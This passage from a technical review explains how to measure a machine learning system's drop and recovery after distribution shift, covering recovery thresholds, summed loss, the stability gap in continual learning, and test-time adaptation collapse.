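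Higher resilience is better under the 2022 definition but worse under the 2024 one. Suppose a random agent would score 20 after the change, and treat the period 1 score as the score before adaptation. By the 2022 definition, A's resilience is then 30 and B's is 60. By the 2024 definition, A's is 40 and B's is 10. A reader who assumed that higher resilience is always better would choose B using the 2022 figures and A using the 2024 figures.

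The 2022 version also depends on how well a random agent scores. If lava in a grid world becomes harmless, a random agent may score higher, which lowers the trained agent's resilience even if its own score stays the same.

*NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) calls the drop novelty impact, and defines it as the success rate before the change minus the success rate immediately after it. It also records the time to adapt, the settled success rates before and after the change, and how much the average time to complete a task has changed. The last measure can show a slowdown that success rates don't capture.

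Their agents gather materials and craft a pogo stick in a grid world. In one test, fences appeared around the trees. An agent that combined planning with learning lost 0.41 of its success rate and needed about 66,000 steps to adapt. One that relied on learning alone lost all its success and needed about 702,000. They settled at similar success rates, 0.95 and 0.92. However, the faster agent now took about 169 more steps per task than before the change, against 91 more for the slower one. (The published formula for this measure subtracts the later time from the earlier one, but the results appear to use the opposite sign.)

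When the crafting table caught fire instead, both agents' success rates fell to zero. This time the agent that relied on learning alone adapted in about 127,000 steps and the planning agent in 252,000. Equal drops were followed by very different recovery times, and the agent that had recovered faster after the other change was now the slower one.

### Summed loss and dynamic regret

Summed loss adds up the shortfall over the whole test:

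L = Σ (c_t − x_t),

where x_t is the system's score in period t and c_t is a reference score. On a graph, this is the area between the reference line and the transition curve. With the old score of 90 as the reference, A loses 40 + 20 + 2 = 62 points and B loses 58. If each period brings 100 requests and the score is the percentage that the system handles correctly, these are the numbers of extra errors.

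The reference can also come from a no-change control, an otherwise identical run in which the environment does not change. Fujimoto and colleagues recommend this for agents in simulated environments. If the simulation is deterministic and both runs use the same random seeds, the runs are identical until the experimenter introduces the change, so any later difference comes from the change. The experimenter then adds up the differences over the remaining episodes and compares algorithms by their totals.

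Regret uses the best available choice as its reference. Static regret compares the system with the single choice that would have done best if kept throughout. Dynamic regret allows the best choice to differ from one moment to the next:

R = Σ (r*_t − r_t),

where r*_t is the highest expected reward available at time t and r_t is the expected reward of the system's own choice.

The difference between static and dynamic regret matters when the environment changes. Suppose one action earns 0.9 per step and another earns 0.1, and after ten steps the payoffs swap for another ten. Either action earns 10 in total if kept throughout, so a system that never switches has zero static regret even though it did not adapt. A system that switched at the right moment would have earned 18, so the dynamic regret is 8.

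In a live service nobody knows the best possible reward, so a tester needs something else to compare the system with. *DriftSurf* (Tahmasbi, Tirthapura and colleagues, 2020) compares its method with an algorithm that is told when each change occurs and trains on all the data since that change and none from before it. This is a demanding standard, since a deployed system usually has to detect the change first.

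Tahmasbi and colleagues also define recovery time by the data the model has learned from, not by how well it performs. They count a system as recovered when its model rests only on data from after the change. Such a model may still perform poorly because it has seen little new data. They also found the opposite case, in which a large model learned to fit old and new data together, and continuing to update it was more efficient than starting again. Such a model could perform well without ever recovering by their definition.

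### Which system suits which use

If every error does the same amount of harm and staff can correct it later, summed loss is the natural measure. By that measure A and B are almost equal. A makes four more errors than B, which would hardly justify choosing B.

B is better if errors cause more trouble when they arrive together. Suppose each period brings 100 requests and staff can correct 20 errors per period. B never makes more than 20, so staff keep up. A makes 50 errors and then 30, which leaves 40 uncorrected after two periods, and the backlog does not clear until period 7. Only B also suits a service that must never score below 75.

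A is better if people can take over for a short time. If staff handled all requests in the first two periods, A would make 2 extra errors afterwards, while B would make 38. A also suits a service that can tolerate a brief failure but must be back above 85 by a deadline in period 4.

B does better than A when changes are frequent. If a new change arrived every two periods, and each did no more damage than the first, A would average 60 and B 80.

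### The old score or the best score possible now

So far, the reference for A and B has been the old score of 90. If the change made the task easier, so that a well-adapted system could now score 95, the 95% threshold would rise to 90.25 and neither system would ever recover. The old reference would be too strict if the task became harder. A system that fell from 90 to a new maximum of 70 would never recover by the old standard, although it could not score any higher.

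Shaker and Hüllermeier measure the fall against the old conditions and the return against the new ones. They measure maximum performance loss against the lower of the performance levels for the old and new conditions. Suppose a system scored 95 under the old conditions, could reach 70 under the new ones, and fell to 63. Its maximum loss is 7/70, or 10%, whereas comparing 63 with the old score would give 34%.

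During a gradual change, neither endpoint is a fair reference, because old and new cases arrive together. Shaker and Hüllermeier therefore calculate a level that some model could at least reach:

max{λ(t)·α*, (1 − λ(t))·β*},

where α* and β* are the settled accuracies on the old and new streams. This is the accuracy of the better of two specialists, one for each set of conditions, on the pessimistic assumption that a specialist gets every case of the other kind wrong. If both settled accuracies are 90, the level at the midpoint is 45. A system above it has not necessarily adapted well, but one below it would have done better by using one of the specialists. In their test on breast cancer data, even the one algorithm that recovered well fell below this level during the change.

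A higher reference does not change how A and B rank by summed loss, since it adds the same amount to both. Measured against 95 instead of 90, A loses 112 points over ten periods and B loses 108. But both totals now grow by 5 points in every later period, and over a long test the total from this permanent gap would far exceed the loss from the transition. It is clearer to report the two separately, for example as 62 points lost on the way to A's settled level and a lasting shortfall of 5 points per period.

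The old score is the right reference for an operator who wants to know when customers will get the service they had before. The best score possible now is a fairer reference for judging how well the system adapted, if the tester can estimate it.

### The threshold

Shaker and Hüllermeier and Balloch both use 95%, but other thresholds would give different results for A and B:

| Share of the old score | Score needed | A recovers | B recovers |
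|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 76.5 | Period 3 | Never falls below |
| 90% | 81 | Period 3 | Period 3 |
| 95% | 85.5 | Period 3 | Period 7 |
| 100% | 90 | Period 4 | Period 10 |

B looks better with a threshold of 85%, the two are equal at 90%, and A looks better from 95% upwards. A tester who picks the threshold after seeing the curves can therefore make either system look better. Testers should choose the threshold beforehand, based on what the service needs. If those needs are unclear, recovery times at several thresholds are more informative than a single one.

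### First crossing or sustained recovery

Scores fluctuate, so a system may cross a threshold by luck and fall back. The drift restoration time of Haug and colleagues stops at the first step that meets the target, even if the score then drops. If each step contains only one case, the first correct answer counts as full recovery.

Larger batches make a false report of recovery less likely but don't rule it out. Suppose a system got 90% of cases right before a change, gets 80% right afterwards, and doesn't improve. In a batch of 10 cases, it has a 38% chance of getting at least 9 right. Over five independent batches, the chance that at least one reaches 90% is about nine in ten, so a test that stops at the first crossing will probably report a recovery falsely. With 100 cases in a batch, the chance that any given batch reaches 90% is under 0.6%.

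A tester can instead require k batches in a row to meet the threshold, and measure recovery time from the change to the start of the first such run. For the same system, with batches of 10, the chance that any given three batches all pass is about 5%. However, a fully recovered system, back at 90%, would pass three in a row only 40% of the time. Unless the tester uses larger batches or sets the threshold slightly below the old score, systems will seem to recover later than they did.

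Repeating the test also helps. Shaker and Hüllermeier advise running it on many random reorderings of the same data and averaging the curves. Averaging gives a smooth curve for the typical run, but it can hide a few runs that went badly.

A tester who wants to know whether a system has recovered and settled needs to check both the level of its scores and their steadiness. To detect when performance has settled, Kozal and colleagues check whether the variance of the last K scores has fallen below a limit. In most of their experiments, K was 30 and the limit was 0.0001, which corresponds to a standard deviation of one percentage point. A system stuck at 50% would pass this check. The check also tended to indicate stability too early during slow changes, and they switched it off when 20% or more of the labels were wrong.

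A system may relapse even after a sustained recovery. The image classifiers of Sójka and colleagues, for example, could have passed a test requiring three good batches in a row long before they collapsed. The required run of successes should cover at least the period over which a relapse is plausible.

### Runs that never recover

A run that has not recovered by the end of a test has no recovery time, and leaving it out of the average makes the system look faster than it is. Suppose that in ten runs of the same test, six recover after 10, 12, 15, 18, 20 and 25 hours, and four have not recovered when the test ends at 100 hours. The average of the six is 16.7 hours. A competing system that recovers in all ten runs, after 30 hours on average, looks almost twice as slow. But the first system's average over all ten runs is at least 50 hours, because the other four runs each lasted 100 hours without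 recovering.

A fairer report would give the share of runs that recovered, here six in ten, and the length of the test. It could add the median recovery time over all runs, here 22.5 hours, with each failure counted as longer than 100 hours. A plot of the share of runs recovered by each hour gives more detail. If some runs ended early for other reasons, survival analysis (the statistics of waiting times) can still use the hours the tester observed.

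Balloch's comparison of eleven learning methods illustrates the problem. Its table of adaptive efficiency includes only runs that converged both before and after the change, though a separate table gives the share of runs that converged afterwards. In one task, lava that used to end the episode became safe and opened a shorter route. Six methods, including ICM and GIRL, tied for the fastest adaptation at about 20,500 steps, with no variation between runs. But Balloch reports that ICM and GIRL often failed to find the shorter route. The old route still worked, so runs that kept to it probably met the convergence criterion at the first check. DIAYN, a method that did find the shorter route, took about 58,000 steps and so looked nearly three times slower.

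Balloch also uses transfer area under the curve, the average of the final score before the change and the mean score after it. DIAYN came first on this measure. The stopping point matters here too, because Balloch describes the mean after the change as running until the agent reaches its final performance. If each system's mean stopped when it first reached its final score, A's would cover four periods and come to 74.5, while B's would cover ten and come to 84.2. A's mean would be nearly ten points lower than B's because A recovered sooner, so both means should cover the same periods.

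A system whose performance never drops can cause a similar confusion. When Goel and colleagues added a chest containing all the materials for the pogo stick, two of their agents kept almost all their success. The published time to adapt is exactly 24,000 steps for both, which is the length of their training, because they trained for a fixed number of episodes. Reporting "no drop" would have been clearer.

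A slow recovery can also look like a permanent failure if the test ends too soon. In the breast cancer test, which had only 683 cases, two tree-based algorithms had not recovered by the end, and Shaker and Hüllermeier suspect that the stream was too short for them to rebuild their trees. They advise using streams long enough for performance to level off. Until it does, it is more accurate to say that an algorithm had not recovered after 683 cases than that it never recovers.

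Summed loss needs no special rule for runs that have not recovered when the test ends, because the tester adds up the shortfall from every period. But the total depends on how long the test lasts. A system that stays ten points below its reference loses 100 points over ten periods and 1,000 over a hundred.

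## How often to measure, and the forgetting that sparse checks miss

Measuring a drop or a recovery requires a curve of performance over time, but infrequent testing can miss the drop, and averaging over many requests can hide it. If a system's success rate falls by 40 points for 20 requests and then returns to normal, eight extra requests fail, but the average falls by only 0.8 points over 1,000 requests and 0.08 points over 10,000. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) shows more generally that the transient part of a learner's average error shrinks toward zero as a task gets longer, provided that the summed transient error grows more slowly than the task.

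Spot checks can miss the 20-request drop. A tester who checks the system once every 1,000 requests, at moments unrelated to the drop, has a 2% chance of catching it. Checking every 100 requests raises the chance to 20%. Only an interval of 20 requests or fewer guarantees a check during the drop, and that check still has to include enough test cases to reveal it.

### Window length and sample size

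To compare success rates p₁ and p₂ at two moments, a tester needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

test runs at each moment. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A fall from 90% to 80% takes about 200 runs per condition. A fall to 50% takes only about 20, while a fall to 85% takes nearly 700.

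All the runs that measure a system at one moment have to start from the same state. This is easy for a neural network, because the tester can save a copy and test it while the original keeps training. An agent that learns from every request is harder to test. To get 200 results for the tenth request after a change, the tester has to replay all ten requests 200 times, or copy the agent's memory and files at that point and run the tenth request from that copy 200 times.

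With only one live run, the tester can pool neighbouring requests into a window and calculate the success rate within it. If the system normally succeeds 90% of the time, the standard error of the window's success rate is 0.3/√w, where w is the number of requests in the window. The table applies this formula to the 40-point drop that lasts 20 requests, assuming the window overlaps the drop as much as possible.

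| Requests in window | Fall in the window's average | Standard error | Fall divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 points | 13.4 points | 3.0 |
| 20 | 40 points | 6.7 points | 6.0 |
| 100 | 8 points | 3.0 points | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 points | 0.9 points | 0.8 |

The drop stands out most when the window is as long as the drop. Shorter windows are noisier, and longer ones average the drop with normal requests. Testers rarely know in advance how long a drop will last, so it makes sense to calculate the curve with several window lengths.

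The position of the windows also affects the size of the measured drop. If the drop falls half in one window of 20 and half in the next, each shows a fall of only 20 points. *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem when researchers cut a data stream into tasks. Slightly moving a cut that lies close to a brief, intense event can change the measured result disproportionately. Overlapping windows avoid this problem.

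However, measuring more windows produces more false alarms. If a system never changes and always succeeds 90% of the time, there is an 89% chance that at least one of 50 separate windows of 20 requests will show 75% or less. A low window by itself is therefore weak evidence of forgetting. The tester should compare it with the lowest window of the same length in a no-change control.

### How testing after every update revealed the stability gap

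In continual learning, researchers train one network on a series of tasks and want it to keep its ability on the earlier ones. They used to test the network mainly after it finished each task. In *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning* (2022), De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars tested networks after every update, meaning every adjustment of the weights from one batch of examples. Accuracy on old tasks fell sharply during the first updates on a new task and then partly recovered, a pattern they named the stability gap.

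Their main experiments used experience replay, a standard defence against forgetting. The network keeps a small store of old examples, and each training batch combines new examples with an equal number from the store. There were four sets of tasks:

- Split-MNIST has five tasks, each with two of the ten handwritten digits.
- Split-CIFAR10 has five tasks, each with two classes of small photographs of animals and vehicles.
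- Split-MiniImagenet has 20 tasks, each with five of 100 classes of photographs.
- Mini-DomainNet keeps the same 126 classes throughout but changes the style of picture, using clip art, paintings, photographs and sketches.

For each dataset, De Lange and colleagues picked the replay settings with the best final accuracy, so the drops occurred in networks that were well tuned by the usual standard. They also defined new measures for the curve between tasks. Let A(Eᵢ, fₙ) be the accuracy on the test set for task i after n updates. While the network is training on task k, its average minimum accuracy is

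min-ACC = (1/(k − 1)) × Σ minₙ A(Eᵢ, fₙ),

where the sum runs over the earlier tasks, i = 1 to k − 1, and n runs from the end of training on task i to the present. It is the lowest score on each old task, averaged over those tasks. Worst-case accuracy combines this with the present accuracy on the current task:

WC-ACC = (1/k) × A(E_k, f_t) + (1 − 1/k) × min-ACC.

At the end of a task, worst-case accuracy cannot exceed ordinary average accuracy, because it uses each old task's lowest score instead of its current one.

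Windowed forgetting, WF^w, does not require the stream to be divided into training tasks. For each test set, take every window of w consecutive checks and find the largest fall from an earlier check m to a later check n:

max over m < n of A(Eᵢ, f_m) − A(Eᵢ, fₙ).

WF^w is the largest such fall in any window so far, averaged over the test sets. Windowed plasticity, WP^w, measures the largest rise in the same way. System A in the earlier example scored 90, 50, 70, 88 and 90, so its windowed forgetting is 40 for any window of two or more checks. Its windowed plasticity is 20 for two checks, 38 for three and 40 for four. A rise can therefore come from recovering an old ability as well as from learning a new one.

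On Split-MiniImagenet, the usual average accuracy after the last task was 32.9%. Worst-case accuracy was 4.1% when De Lange and colleagues tested after every update and 7.1% when they tested after every thousandth. Their worst-case accuracies for all four datasets, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | Every update | Every 10th | Every 100th | Every 1,000th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST | 77.7 | 81.3 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
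| Split-CIFAR10 | 17.9 | 18.3 | 17.4 | 17.0 |
| Split-MiniImagenet | 4.1 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Mini-DomainNet | 13.7 | 15.1 | 18.3 | 18.9 |

The tasks lasted only about 200 to 500 updates, so checking every 1,000 updates means less than one check per task. On Split-MiniImagenet, most of the difference between 32.9 and 4.1 comes from looking at the worst moment instead of the last one, and frequent testing accounts for just three points. Frequency mattered far more on Split-MNIST, where checks 100 updates apart missed nearly 15 points of the drop. On Split-CIFAR10 it made little difference on average, because even sparse checks showed accuracy on old tasks falling to around zero. But in two of the five runs, checking every 100 updates completely missed one task's fall to zero.

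The window in WF^w is measured in checks, not updates. A window of ten checks covers ten updates when the system is checked after every update and 1,000 when it is checked every 100 updates, so windowed forgetting is comparable only between tests with the same schedule.

De Lange and colleagues also varied the number of test images. On Split-MiniImagenet, windowed forgetting over 100 checks was 71.6 points with 100 test images per task, 64.6 with 1,000, and 64.2 with the full test sets. Noise exaggerates any measure based on extremes, as with the 50 windows above, but the figure from 1,000 images is close enough for most purposes. Testing on examples from the training data gave nearly the same minimum accuracy but overstated windowed forgetting, at 79.9 points. An operator with no labelled data to spare could still use old training examples as a warning system.

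### Larger changes and larger gaps

To see how the size of a change affects the gap, De Lange and colleagues trained a network on three versions of the full set of handwritten digits, rotating the images further each time. When the rotation between tasks increased from 10 to 80 degrees, final average accuracy fell by 6.6 points, but average minimum accuracy fell by 25.1, from 94.3% to 69.2%. Going from 60 to 80 degrees added only 1.1 points to the usual measure of forgetting, but 5.0 to windowed forgetting over ten checks. Final scores therefore understated the extra disruption from larger changes.

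Their explanation concerns the gradient, the direction in which each update moves the weights. With replay, it is a weighted sum of two parts:

∇L = α∇L_plasticity + (1 − α)∇L_stability.

The plasticity part improves the new task and the stability part protects the old ones. When training on an old task has converged, its error is near a minimum and its gradient is near zero, so the first updates on a new task follow almost only the new examples. The stability part grows only after these updates have damaged the old abilities, and the network then relearns some of what it lost.

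An invented example with two weights, x and y, shows the effect. The old task is solved whenever x = y, with error ½(x − y)², and the new task is solved when x = 1, with error ½(x − 1)². Training starts at x = y = 0, and each update subtracts half the gradient of the summed errors. At first the old task's gradient is zero, so x moves to 0.5 while y stays at 0. The difference x − y goes from 0 to 0.5, then 0.25, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.16, and shrinks toward zero as both weights approach 1. The old task was part of the objective throughout, and moving the two weights together would have kept it solved.

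Other defences against forgetting have the same weakness. Some penalise changes in the network's weights, and others penalise changes in its outputs. Both penalties are zero before the first update, because nothing has changed yet. De Lange and colleagues found stability gaps with both kinds. They also found one with Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), which adjusts any update that would raise the error on stored examples. GEM's gap was larger than that of ordinary replay, although the gradient argument suggested that GEM might avoid the gap. They only partly explained this result.

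### The gap with all the old data, and with no change at all

A small store represents the old tasks imperfectly, but this does not fully explain the gap seen with replay. In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) kept all the old training data and gave every past task its full weight, and the gap remained. In one set of tasks made from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, average minimum accuracy was 42.9% and final accuracy was 52.4%. With a limited store, both were lower, at 33.2% and 48.6%.

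Hess and colleagues argue that researchers should also change the route training takes to its goal, because earlier work found paths between old and new solutions along which error on the old task stays low. Their own attempt, which added GEM's adjustment to replay, raised minimum accuracy on rotated digits only from 83.1% to 84.1% and lowered it on the CIFAR-100 tasks from 33.2% to 7.2%.

They also report, as an exception, that the curves showed no clear gap when the network saw each new photograph only once, at least with the settings they had chosen. De Lange and colleagues did find gaps in single-pass training, on Split-MNIST and Split-CIFAR10, so the result depends on the data and settings. One of the single-pass runs of Hess and colleagues had a minimum of 35.5% and a final average of 49.8%, even without a clear gap. Accuracy may have started low and risen, so the tester has to look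 at the curve to see whether a low minimum reflects a temporary drop.

Lee and Storkey (2023), in *Chunking*, kept the data distribution constant. They divided each of three image datasets into ten random chunks with the same mix of classes and trained a network on one chunk after another. Accuracy on separate test images still dropped at the start of new chunks. The only exception was plain training on CIFAR-10, where they think general noise hid the drops. They suggest that the network fits each chunk too closely, so it has a high error on the next one and makes large updates that damage what it had learned.

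An operator who retrains a model after a product launch and sees a dip in performance may blame the launch, when retraining on another batch of data from before the launch would have caused a dip too. The no-change control for a retrained model should therefore include retraining on fresh data from the old conditions.

The gap also appears in reinforcement learning. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven, 2026) trained four algorithms to balance a pole on a moving cart. Each learned three versions of the task in turn, with the same physics and rewards but a different transformation of the numbers describing the cart and pole. The agents could keep practising every earlier version, yet with all four algorithms, performance on an old version dropped sharply after at least one switch. The pattern persisted when Pusch and colleagues kept the learning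 algorithm's internal records instead of resetting them, so the resets were not the cause.

They tested every 15 steps for the first 30,000 steps of each task and every 250 steps after that. This schedule suits any change with a known start because it concentrates the checks where a short drop is most likely. They also tested networks on the straight line between the weights saved at the end of successive tasks. For two of the algorithms, these intermediate networks did about as well on the first task as the saved ones, even though performance had dropped sharply during training. For the other two, performance also dropped along the straight line, so a path that avoids the drop, if one exists, must be curved.

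### Phasing in the new objective

If the first updates do the damage, training can start with a small weight on the new task. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, replace the abrupt switch with

J_α = (1 − α)J_s + αJ_t,

where J_s is the old training objective, J_t is the new one, and α rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a chosen number of updates. In the two-weight example, a related change is to keep the old task's weight fixed and raise the new task's weight by a tenth with each update. The difference x − y then peaks at 0.18 instead of 0.5. The price is slower learning, since after eight updates x has reached 0.66 instead of 0.87.

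On Split-CIFAR10, Patil and colleagues plot a much smaller temporary drop with phasing in than with an abrupt switch, though they give no figure for the reduction. Their numbers come from a different experiment and measure forgetting at the end of training. They took a large image model trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and trained it further on pictures in one new style at a time:

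| Training method | Final accuracy on ImageNet | Final accuracy on the new style |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt switch | 14.0% | 75.9% |
| Phasing in over the first 5% of training | 50.3% | 76.1% |
| Phasing in over the first 25% | 78.8% | 76.2% |
| Phasing in over all of training | 83.9% | 76.4% |
| Constant replay of ImageNet | 83.9% | 76.2% |

Constant replay preserved the old ability as well as phasing in over the whole run. Replay for only the first 5% of training reached 51.5%, about the same as phasing in over that period. The old data probably account for most of the benefit here, with the gradual transition adding a little accuracy on the new style. Phasing in also needs access to the old objective, extra computation at the start and a well-chosen length. In tests on sequences of unrelated tasks, the best length was 500 updates for one kind of change and 5,000 for another, and phasing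 in over each whole task made learning worse.

*Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) alters the updates in another way, adjusting their strength by a rule inspired by the brain. It also describes an earlier method that averages the weights across task changes, which takes extra computation. Methods that reserve separate parts of a network for each task avoid the gap altogether, because later training doesn't change the parts that old tasks rely on. But these methods usually require a task label for each input, and old tasks cannot benefit from what the network learns later.

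### Language models under continued training

The clearest measurement of this forgetting in a language model comes from Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*. They trained Llama 2 7B, which had learned mostly from English text, for another 10,000 steps on Basque text. To track one ability the model already had, they wrote a test that needs no knowledge of any language. The model sees a few lists of numbers or letters, each followed by one of its items, and has to infer the rule, such as "pick the largest", and apply it to a new list.

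The original model got 44.7% of these right. When it was trained further on Basque text alone, its accuracy fell almost to zero within the first few steps, then slowly climbed to 20.1% by the end. When English made up a fifth of the training text, it finished at 43.4%. Training with the English mixture also led to a higher final score on Basque exam and reading questions, 34.1% compared with 28.9% for Basque alone. Guessing would score about 26% on those questions.

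Perplexity, the usual measure of progress, did not reveal this damage. It measures how poorly a model predicts text, and on Basque it improved from 23.6 to 3.6 with Basque text alone and to 3.4 with the mixture. The two curves looked alike throughout, so an operator who tracked only perplexity would have missed the damage however often they tested. Scores on the Basque questions diverged only around step 3,000, long after scores on the list test had collapsed.

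Elhady and colleagues link the collapse to how far the weights moved. Without English, they moved further in the first ten steps than they did in the entire run with English. Including English for only the first 1,000 steps worked about as well as including it throughout, with 42.9% on the list test and 35.1% on the Basque questions. So did repeatedly averaging the weights with their earlier values, using Basque text alone. (As published, the averaging formula for this run is equivalent to shrinking every update to 8% of its size. This is hard to reconcile with another of their experiments, in which cutting the learning rate to a tenth hindered learning Basque, so anyone copying the method should check how the code applies it.)

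The size of the lasting loss varied between models and languages. Llama 3.1 8B, which already predicted Basque much better, ended at 41.2% on the list test after Basque-only training, almost exactly where it started. Llama 2 7B lost more than ten points when trained on Arabic or Indonesian, even with English in the mixture. Elhady and colleagues call their Basque result an extreme case of the stability gap because recovery was so incomplete, but it could equally be described as ordinary forgetting with a slight rebound.

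*Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, calls the gap in continued pretraining "theoretically underexplained". It finds that mixing in 5% to 15% of the earlier kind of data consistently preserves general abilities, although the best share varies. Patil and colleagues studied instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests. Using the small model OLMo-1B, they compared switching abruptly to the new data with phasing it in over 16 to 128 updates. When they chose the learning rate based on general tests, phasing in the data gave equal or better scores on those tests, but these were again scores at the end of training.

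A dip between two saved versions may be ordinary fluctuation rather than a stability gap. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) found that task scores fluctuate during ordinary pretraining and that combining several saved versions makes them steadier. Before attributing a dip to new data, a tester therefore needs to know how much the scores varied before that data was introduced. Combining versions helps when choosing a model to release, but it could hide the short drops a tester is looking for.

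A large drop can also have an unclear cause. In *Where It Breaks* (2026), an agent that learned to play Pac-Man from images cleared the game in 163 of 192 training attempts (85%) in one batch and 93 of 192 (48%) in the next. If the attempts were independent, that drop is far too large to be sampling noise. But the starting positions changed between the batches, so the agent may have become worse, the games may have become harder, or both.

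### Systems that serve users only between updates

Most of this evidence comes from small image classifiers that learned a few classes at a time, with abrupt switches between tasks. It shows that a network can lose an old ability and regain much of it between two routine tests, even with all the old data available. But it does not show how large or common such drops are in commercial models, which are much bigger and start from far broader training.

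Many operators also keep the old version in service until retraining has finished, so nobody outside the company uses the intermediate versions. A drop in accuracy that fully recovers before release takes computation and time but causes no errors for users. For them, the transition is mainly the period when the old version runs under the new conditions, plus any lasting loss of performance in its replacement. De Lange and colleagues' worst-case accuracy of 4.1% would be a misleading estimate of the service those users receive.

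Users encounter the gap when training stops before old abilities recover. If recovery takes 100 updates and an operator releases a new version every night after 50, the first release after a change will come out before those abilities return. Llama 2's early collapse on the list test suggests that a short training run can be riskier than a long one for abilities outside the new data. Before each release, the operator should test the exact version to be released on both old and new tasks, and keep the previous version in service until the new one passes.

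Forgetting between checks is a greater risk for systems that update their weights while answering requests, because users receive answers from every intermediate version. These systems include models that adapt on unlabelled inputs, which can also collapse for other reasons. The lowest score across frequent checks is a reasonable estimate of the worst service that users of such a system could have received. Testing this often takes a lot of compute. With ten old tasks and 1,000 test images for each, one check processes 10,000 images, while a single update in De Lange and colleagues' larger experiments trained on 256.

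Testers can run fewer tests by saving a copy of the weights at every update for a short period after the change and testing only some of the copies at first. If two neighbouring results differ by more than they do in the no-change control, the tester can then test the copies in between. This method will still miss a drop that begins and ends between two tested copies, so the gap between copies in the first round has to be no longer than the shortest drop that would matter to users.

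The gradient explanation doesn't apply to a language-model agent with fixed weights, such as the refund agent, but the sampling problem does. Solving it takes more resources for such an agent because each result requires a complete run.

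## Testing models that adapt on unlabelled inputs

A model under test-time adaptation changes its weights while it serves users, without any correct answers to learn from. At each step a batch of inputs arrives, the model predicts, and the predictions go out. The model then adjusts its weights to improve a stand-in objective, one that needs no labels, and the next batch arrives. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a survey of the field, describe the update as a gradient step:

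θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(xₜ; θₜ),

where θₜ stands for the weights at step t, xₜ for the batch, η for the step size and L for the stand-in objective.

Tent, a 2021 method that many others build on, adjusts the model to lower the entropy of its predictions. For a prediction that gives class c the probability p_c, the entropy is −Σ p_c ln p_c. A prediction of 60% cat and 40% dog has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% cat and 10% dog has 0.33. Lowering entropy makes the model more confident in whichever class it already favours. Methods of this kind usually train only the scale and shift parameters in the normalisation layers. In tests by Lim and colleagues, the ETA method trained 53,100 of a network's 25.5 million parameters.

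Because prediction comes before the update, the first batch after a change meets weights that the model adapted to the old conditions.

### How errors build into collapse

The entropy objective has a useless perfect solution. A model that puts every input in the same class with full confidence has zero entropy.

A small invented model illustrates adaptation that lowers entropy. The model sorts images into two classes by a score z and gives the first class the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Half the images belong to the first class and score +1, and the other half belong to the second and score −1, so the model classifies them all correctly with 73% confidence. Adaptation can change only a bias b, which the model adds to every score. A step that lowers the entropy moves b in proportion to the average of zp(1 − p) over the batch.

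When b is zero, the two groups of images pull it equally in opposite directions. If an unbalanced batch pushes b to 0.2, the scores become 1.2 and −0.8. One group now pulls b up by 0.21 and the other pulls it down by 0.17, so b keeps rising. Once b passes 1, the model puts every image in the first class, and accuracy falls to 50% even though entropy has improved.

If the scores start at +2 and −2, which corresponds to 88% confidence, the upward pull is 0.20 and the downward pull is 0.22, so b returns to zero after the same disturbance. In this example, a small disturbance grows if the starting confidence is below about 82% and fades if it is higher. Real networks have far more parameters, but the example suggests why collapse is more likely under severe changes, which lower a model's confidence in its predictions.

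Lim and colleagues tracked ten of the 1,000 classes while ETA adapted to a hard stream of damaged photographs. The model predicted a wide range of classes at first, but the range narrowed abruptly, and by the end the model never predicted any of the ten. Objectives other than entropy have the same weakness when the model supplies its own labels, as Sójka and colleagues' image classifiers did.

### Protocols for ordering the changes

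Most tests use photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet-C has larger ones in 1,000 classes. Researchers arrange these images in several ways:

- In a test with resets, the model returns to its original weights before each corruption. This measures adaptation to one condition but prevents any build-up of errors.
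- In a continual sequence, which has been the standard since 2022, the corruptions follow one another without resets. The model gets no signal when one ends. Each lasts for 10,000 images in the CIFAR sets and 5,000 in ImageNet-C.
- In a gradual stream, one corruption fades out while the next fades in, so some batches contain a blend.
- In a recurring stream, earlier corruptions return.
- In a very long stream, the changes continue for a million images or more.

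Some protocols also vary how long each condition lasts, or fill a batch with related images, as a video camera would.

*SloMo-Fast* (Iftee, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) ran the same methods under eleven protocols. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-100-C for Tent and for ROID, a later method that keeps mixing the original weights back in. The unadapted model's error rate was 46.4%.

| Protocol | Tent | ROID |
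|---|---|---|
| Reset before each corruption | 31.1% | 30.4% |
| Continual sequence | 62.2% | 29.3% |
| Gradual changes | 75.9% | 24.3% |
| Recurring corruptions | 34.7% | 29.4% |
| Corruptions mixed together | 82.5% | 35.0% |
| Mixed corruptions, then a sequence | 97.1% | 29.4% |

With resets, the two methods look almost equally good. Without them, Tent does worse than no adaptation in four of the five protocols, and its worst result is close to the 99% error rate of random guessing. Tent's error also depends on the order of the corruptions, and was 52.8% when they ran from easy to hard and 66.7% in the reverse order.

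Published scores for the same method can differ widely even under protocols with the same name. For Tent on CIFAR-100-C in a continual sequence, Maharana and colleagues report 34.2%, while Iftee and colleagues report 62.2%. On ImageNet-C, Iftee and colleagues report 82.5% in one comparison and 62.6% in another. Anyone choosing a method should rerun the candidates under one protocol, with the unadapted model as a control.

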